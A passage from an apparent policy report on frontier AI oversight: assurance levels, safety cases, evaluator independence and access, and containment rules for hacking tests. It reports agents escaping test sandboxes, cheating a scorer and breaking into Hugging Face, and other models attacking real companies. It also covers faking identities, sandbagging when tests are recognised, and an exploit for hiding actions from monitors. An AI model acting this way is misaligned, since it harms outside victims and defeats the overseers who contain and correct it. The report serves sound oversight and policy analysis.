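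OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains much of what the list above requires, including the number of attempts behind its success rates and the time Apollo had for testing. But Apollo tested a near-final version, so to apply its findings to the released model, a regulator would need to know what OpenAI changed afterwards and whether anyone repeated the tests.

A tester may try to retest a system after a fix and be unable to, as when AISI couldn't check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. A regulator would then have good evidence of the flaw but only the developer's word that the fix worked.

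### How much confidence an auditor can offer

An auditor's opinion also needs a label showing how much work supports it. In financial reporting, an accountant who gives limited assurance states that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. An accountant who gives reasonable assurance has gathered enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects, though this still isn't a guarantee.

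Brundage and colleagues call the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) "limited assurance." The levels differ in how long auditors work, what they can see, and how much they rely on the company's own statements.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Query several versions, turn filters on and off, and do limited red teaming | Capabilities that are hard to elicit, and deliberate concealment |
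| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Repeat some of the company's tests, red team extensively and interview staff | Problems outside their sample, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any system or decision and monitor continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verify hardware and logs, make surprise inspections and use several independent teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

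For the invented developer, an AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a novice could reliably get help. A company could easily shorten this in an advertisement to "auditors found that novices cannot get help", which is a stronger claim. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat the retest, check that the tested model was the one on sale, and confirm that managers had followed their own release rule.

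In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. They targeted early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, provided that substantial investment started soon.

Even AAL-1 includes some red teaming, which the Illinois audits don't require. If a developer tells a regulator it has passed an audit, the regulator should ask which claim the auditor checked and whether the auditor tested anything.

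### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety arguments much earlier, while a model is still in training. A company would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult when each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

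The top claim here would differ from the one in the biological case, because the developer has to show that it can keep the model from causing harm during training, even if the model tries to cheat or escape its test environment. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes three areas the documents should cover: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, and monitoring it as it runs. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

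By the same account, another member of the team would write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The training team would have to answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the research head or a vice-president would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the evidence. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company would immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

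These checks are detailed, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later deployment. The invented assistant would still need a separate argument about novices before its release.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to outside customers, according to *OpenAI's Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's leaders then proposed that every developer show that its safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not specify how the requirement would be enforced or what role governments would play.

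OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. If the duty to write a safety case began at such a threshold, a regulator would need its own way to tell when a developer had reached it.

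### Does a safety case invite one-sided argument?

A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to write a persuasive case for releasing it. The writers start from the conclusion that the model is safe and look for evidence to support it, and they may notice favourable test results more readily than unfavourable ones. A reader can also mistake a long, well-organised document for a sound one.

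This has happened in aviation. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case, which had left out the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that other forms of evidence have the same bias. A developer can choose flattering results for a system card too, and a card needn't explain how those results justify a release. A safety case states its assumptions, so a critic can look for the weakest one. In the invented case, a critic who doubts that the testers were better than real attackers can work out how much the risk would rise if they weren't.

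The reply works only if someone has the time, access and authority to challenge the case. OpenAI's dissenting report is a good start, but a colleague who writes it may worry about delaying a launch. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

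A regulator could reduce the bias by having an outsider with the same access to the evidence write the opposing case. It could also give the safety case to a new red team and pay them to disprove its weakest claim. If the safety case relies on the account bans, for example, the testers would spend their time creating new accounts instead of repeating attacks that the filters already stop.

A regulator should also be free to reject a safety case for incompleteness alone. Otherwise critics would have to prove that the model was dangerous, when a safety case is meant to make the developer show that it is acceptably safe.

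### When the evidence expires

Three months after release, the hypothetical developer connects its assistant to a web search tool, which lets it find and combine material it didn't have in the test. A month later, the developer installs a cheaper filter and gives one customer a version with looser restrictions. The model hasn't changed, but the original test no longer covers any of these products.

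Brundage and colleagues call it configuration drift when changes around a model make an earlier finding incomplete or out of date. The cause can be as small as a new filter threshold or a rule that sends some users' requests to another model. They also warn about audits that examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, such as the customer's version here. They propose stating the conditions under which a finding holds and withdrawing the finding automatically when an important condition is no longer met.

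Evidence can also become outdated when the developer has changed nothing. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, novices no longer need a day and a half for each answer, and the estimate of *p*₁ is wrong. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teaming to continue after release, with testers watching public forums and buying jailbreaks on black markets. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after the safeguards fail, so a developer that responds within one month has time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Those figures depend on the example's inputs and don't justify a month's delay for every threat.

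Another company's release can also change the estimate. If a rival publishes a free model that gives novices the same help, the invented assistant's estimated added risk falls because novices could get that help elsewhere, even though the total danger has risen. A regulator that looked only at the risk each product adds could approve a series of dangerous models.

Even the research behind a safety case can go out of date. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues supported one sub-claim partly with evidence that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That support is weaker after the 2026 findings on models that recognise tests and can underperform undetected. A developer reusing the 2025 argument would need new evidence for that sub-claim.

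Scheduled reviews catch some of these changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders the EU Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. The commitment to revise after such changes matters more than the schedule, because a product can change many times in six months.

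Most changes don't require the developer to repeat everything. After adding web search, the developer would have to review the test requests, repeat the capability tests with search turned on, and attack the new product. If it hired the same testers, it could keep the evidence of their qualifications. If someone published a universal jailbreak, the capability results might still be valid, but the developer would have to fix the safeguards urgently and retest them.

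## Who can test independently, and with what access

A regulator that wants an outsider to challenge a developer's safety case needs someone who can do the work, and the developer must give that person access. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, as Hatheway points out, and private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

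### Five kinds of tester

Developers' own teams know the model best and can test it on a scale that outsiders rarely match. In late 2024 a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team launched a thousand copies of a model at once, each instructed to break into a simulated target, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in the same article that companies in a race can easily persuade themselves to cut testing "a little bit short".

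Contractors bring specialist skills and more distance from the developer. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, OpenAI pays its outside assessors in money or subsidised computing and says the payment never depends on the result. Assessors may still hope for another contract. The developer may also control what contractors publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

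Licensed verifiers would have a firmer legal position, but nobody has licensed one yet. Government institutes have no sales at stake and can use secret intelligence, but in Britain and the United States they need the developer's agreement to test its systems.

Unpaid researchers do not report to anyone at the company, but they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. More than 200 researchers described this risk as a "chilling effect" in an open letter in March 2024 (ReadWrite, *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*). Few can afford large experiments. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns of a "tokenocracy" in which only people with enough computing power can do the research that holds developers to account (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026).

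| Tester | Independence | Expertise | Access | Security clearance | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Weak | Knows the model best | Full | Depends on the person | The company decides |
| Paid contractor | Moderate, but wants repeat work | Strong in its speciality | Set by contract | Depends on the firm | The company can usually hold back confidential material |
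| Licensed verifier | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Unproven | A legal right under the FRONTIER Act | Depends on the licensing rules | Reports to the government; the developer publishes a redacted version |
| Government institute | No sales at stake, but open to political pressure | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks | By agreement in Britain and the United States | Yes, where the work needs it | Limited by secrecy and its agreements |
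| Unpaid researcher | Strong | Broad but uneven | The public product | Rare | Free to publish, at some legal risk |

### What each level of access reveals

Testers can find many weak safeguards through ordinary use of a product. Independent researchers found this way that some models were vulnerable to requests in less common languages, as 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reported in 2024. But a customer who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

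Early access and some knowledge of a product's design help testers find flaws that involve several components. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The experts first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

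A model's written reasoning can reveal that the model recognised a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that its joint study with Apollo depended on being able to read this reasoning.

A reviewer with internal documents can check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). When METR reviewed part of a different Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk, a problem that attacking the model wouldn't have exposed.

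Weights and training records can reveal a tendency that does not show in the model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous evaluation requires information about training and deployment, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) cited their paper in its advice to California.

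Access to staff, code and internal systems lets testers examine a company's internal controls, which customers never see. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

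### When the company pays its auditor

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. They add that studies of financial auditing have found a systematic bias towards results that suit management. AI evaluators can have other conflicts too, such as owning shares in a developer where they used to work or hoping for a job there later.

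After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, required the lead audit partner to rotate every five years, and set up a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors must now choose them.

In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors systematically reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported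 much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Regulators could adapt this to AI. If five developers each paid $4 million a year into a fund, it could buy 20 assessments at $1 million each, and the regulator would choose the evaluators. A developer then couldn't deny an evaluator its next job for reporting a serious flaw. But a red-team exercise is harder to check than a measurement of smoke, because a second team might find a different flaw, or none, even if the first team had worked honestly. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how well assignment or pooled fees would work alone.

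Rotation would prevent evaluators from becoming too close to one developer, but it requires replacements, who are in short supply. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed protecting trade secrets by barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This restriction would make the shortage worse.

Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to apply. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has called for a rule that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, would struggle to meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

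Liability could also make evaluators more careful. The first German inspection association, founded after a boiler explosion in 1865, inspected and insured its members' boilers, so it had a financial reason to find faults. But a small non-profit can't insure against a catastrophe, and the threat of unlimited damages might make it stop testing. Fathom (2026) prefers competition between verifiers with revocable licences. Competition may produce better tests if the regulator assigns the work, but verifiers may compete to be lenient if developers choose their own.

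### What catastrophic-risk audits leave out

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, addressed these problems in a September 2026 paper. Its co-author Miranda Bogen directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper warns about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, and about "regulatory moats" that protect established companies from competitors.

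CDT also observes that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophic risk too. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had followed its plan for reducing biological weapons risk, even if a hiring tool built on the developer's model was rejecting qualified women. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, Bogen said her organisation concentrates on the technology already in people's lives.

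A single audit probably shouldn't cover everything. A team that knows how to test whether a model helps people build weapons may know little about discrimination law, and adding subjects to a short assessment would make each part shallower. But if a legislature requires only an audit for catastrophic risks, companies and regulators may focus their money and attention on those risks. A separate duty to test for discrimination would avoid this.

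Tests for discrimination often need less privileged access. Before she joined Meta, Bogen helped show that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased results. The research relied on buying ads as any customer could.

Bogen also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A company may do nothing even after an evaluator publishes a serious problem, so someone else must have the power to require a fix.

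### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

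The companies initially offered less generous terms. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

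Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to everyone. It is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
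- METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which adds employee-like access.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. That fear would weaken any evaluation that relies on interviews.

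On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will investigate whether models could work covertly against their developers. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks closer to consulting than to an audit.

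This access is valuable but falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluation teams and chooses which staff they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which the Illinois auditors will have to determine.

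### How few people do the work

Together, the two companies have named six outside evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty (Accenture's AI business). Anthropic is also in talks with others, including Hugging Face. Other evaluators exist, but CNBC also describes the field as a "handful" of small groups, mostly non-profits.

Their recent assignments show how little time they get and how much they may have to leave out.

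| Assignment in 2026 | People | Time | Limits on what outsiders could see or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Not stated | One month | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | Three weeks | The public got a broad summary of a 61-page report, and the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own |
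| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | 3 | Six days on site | The volume of records forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Since October | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
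| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | Six weeks | No publication of results about internal-only models |

Redactions don't always matter. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader can rely on such a statement only if the evaluator is also free to say that something important was removed. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in the monitoring review that summer.

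The Hugging Face inquiry shows the effect of short visits. OpenAI first allowed two days on site and later extended the total to six, which gave three investigators at most 18 person-days there. They reported that their AI assistants had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Tests before a release can be even shorter: Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs rejects the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people with an employee's access would spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's reading. Krell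 is right that six people cannot do a full audit, but they can investigate one training run or one incident well if they choose the question themselves.

Mandatory testing could attract more evaluators, but training them would take time. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx imagines three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for each appointment, which could keep a new company out as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the supply and independence of assessors every year, which could reveal a shortage but wouldn't fix it.

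### Matching the tester to the test

Developers' own teams should do most of the red teaming during development. They can attack a new version the day it is built and report any flaws to the people who can fix them. Outsiders should check the teams' records and repeat a sample of their tests.

Government institutes are the best choice for testing whether a model can help with weapons and advanced cyberattacks, because they have classified knowledge. They should have access to a version of the model without safeguards, its written reasoning, and enough computing power to draw out its abilities. They can't publish everything, so a court or a legislative committee with security clearances should be able to review their findings.

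Hired red teams can test whether safeguards hold if the regulator chooses them and pays them from pooled fees. They need details of the filters and the right to retest after a fix. Once the product is on sale, unpaid researchers can try far more languages, uses and attacks than any contract would cover, and can look for discrimination that a catastrophic-risk audit would miss.

Licensed verifiers are better suited to checking whether a company kept its promises and whether its safety case is coherent. They need unredacted documents and private interviews with staff more than access to the model's weights. Ordinary audit firms could learn part of this work, which would free the scarce AI specialists for technical tests.

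Embedded evaluators are well suited to examining how a company's most capable models behave during training and internal use, which outsiders find hardest to study. The work takes code, training records and months inside the company, so a law could require it only of the few largest developers. The law should also give evaluators a right to stay, because under the present pledges a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement.

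## Whether compulsory tests can be run safely and reported candidly

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In such tests, testers run a model without its usual safeguards, give it software tools and difficult targets, and may repeat this thousands of times. A law that requires more testing would lead to more of these runs, so it also has to cover what testers report and how they contain the models.

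### How a test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve hidden text. It wanted to measure the full hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, so it left off the filters that block such work in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access.

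The sandboxes all installed software through one internal service, and flaws in that service meant they were not isolated. Agents exchanged messages through the service and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, looking for material about the test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden texts by cheating. They believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check, so the agents didn't need to fool it.

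Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the software service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

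OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It now requires them for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also isolating risky work more strictly and clarifying who can stop a run or approve its restart.

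### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, which operated the test environments, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models were told they had none, but the connection was open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

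Meta also attributed a break-in to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the contractor's environments had "unintentionally" allowed internet access. A critic quoted by The Record objected that Irregular was blurring the difference between a single root cause and a single incident. An incident report should record both the root cause and each incident, because one contractor's mistake can affect several developers and many victims.

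Having the government do the testing wouldn't remove the problem. AISI gave agents internet access in one set of tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real maintainers of open-source software. AISI found no resulting harm, and no model had escaped its sandbox, because the testers had allowed the internet access.

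In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models wrote that they thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite strong evidence against it.

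### What a testing mandate would have to require

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed rules for containing these tests, as conditions Anthropic now asks outside testers to accept. Under these conditions, cyber tests should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The instructions should state which systems the model may attack.

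A statute could turn the main conditions into duties and leave the technical details to a standard that an agency can update. The standard should require at least two independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw doesn't give the model access to the internet. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that every task is solvable, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. This is sensible for simple exercises but difficult for the hardest ones because, as Wijk and colleagues point out, experts can't always tell whether a software flaw can be exploited. If testers removed every task that no model had solved, they could miss the first sign of a new capability. They could instead let a model stop and report that a task seems impossible.

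Live supervision needs a monitor that can end a run and a person with authority to keep it stopped. The monitor can't rely only on what the model writes, so testers should also watch the model's actions and network traffic. When Anthropic tried its after-the-fact reasoning monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

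Dividing responsibility between the developer and the contractor is harder. The developer supplies a model without its usual safeguards and chooses the contractor, so it should be responsible for the test as a whole. The contractor knows the environment it built and should be responsible for its settings. Anthropic and Irregular's misunderstanding shows why both should sign off on the check before a test begins, and either should be able to stop the test. A mandate could also require insurance, as the EU already does for testers who run simulated attacks on its banks, so that a small contractor could compensate victims.

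### Rules that exclude the test

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

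But the U.S. House of Representatives text counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that a breach identical to the one at Hugging Face wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. A lawyer could argue that a test stops being red teaming once the model escapes, because the bill defines red teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment". Even then, the exclusion may still apply, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" and ExploitGym was plainly structured.

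Some exclusion is justified because red teams try to make models sabotage a shutdown or hide what they are doing, and a company shouldn't have to report an emergency every time a red team succeeds. The bill could exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Any unauthorised access to an outside system would then count, even if it caused little damage.

As of 26 November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

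Other laws leave gaps too. California's officials decided that SB 53 didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules apply to a model still in testing. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53, which would require monitoring during training and evaluation, comes closer to a containment duty. A reporting duty also needs to be paired with a duty to look for incidents, because SB 53's normal deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August.

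### Why a company might prefer not to look

Suppose the maker of the email assistant pays for a thorough red-team exercise that finds 40 flaws. It fixes 35 before release, and a hospital later loses patient letters through one of the other five. The hospital's lawyers can demand the report and use it to show that the company knew about the danger. A rival that barely tested may also have been negligent, but no document proves what it knew. A cautious company lawyer might therefore recommend a shorter test or a less detailed report.

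OpenAI's experience shows that legal exposure can quickly follow a disclosure. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general told the company on 3 August to preserve its records of the attack. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California followed on 30 September. These officials were investigating a real break-in that the victim had already made public, so they weren't simply punishing OpenAI for candour. But another company would consider the legal risk when deciding whether to search its old test logs.

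Outside investigators feel this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement calls in drafting and redaction were affected by worry about discouraging developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had set the scope of their inquiry, which excluded the company's own investigation and its planned fixes.

Invented figures make the incentive easier to see. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one of its past tests broke into someone's system. A full search would find any break-in, and reporting it would cost $50 million in claims and fines. If a break-in happened and the company doesn't search, there is only a 5 per cent chance that somebody else will discover it.

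| Rule | Expected cost if the company searches | Expected cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in costs $50 million, whoever finds it | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| A break-in the company reports itself costs $5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| The same, and one that others find costs $150 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |

Under these assumptions, leniency alone doesn't make searching worthwhile. The company also needs to face a larger penalty for failing to search, and the difference would have to cover the cost of the search.

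### Making candour cheaper and shallow testing dearer

Confidential filing is the easiest remedy to enact. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from public-records laws, as California already does for incident reports. Rivals and journalists then can't use those laws to get a filing, but an injured customer can still ask a court for the company's own copy. Secrecy can also stop other developers from learning about a shared problem. If one of Irregular's clients had noticed and reported the open connection in the spring, the agency would have needed to warn the others without naming the client.

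Aviation has a useful precedent for candid reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and published the lessons without names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. The AI Kill Switch Act offers a weaker incentive because it treats voluntary disclosure as one of several factors in setting a fine.

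Legislators could also limit how courts use findings. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect a red team's analysis and recommendations while leaving the test logs and evidence of harm available. The protection should lapse if the company knew of a serious flaw and didn't fix it within a set time. Without that condition, a company could hide a known danger from a court by putting it in a red-team report.

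These protections don't make a lazy company test harder, because a company that finds no flaws has none to report. Penalties for shallow testing are also needed. They should depend on effort, such as the hours spent, the testers' access and the variety of attacks, rather than on whether the team missed a flaw. Even good teams miss flaws, and penalizing every miss would give companies another reason to hide flaws they discover later.

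The best approach is probably to keep filings confidential, narrowly limit the use of test results in court and penalize poor effort in testing. Broad immunity from lawsuits would take too much from victims, especially while regulators have so little capacity to replace private claims.

### Researchers who test without an invitation

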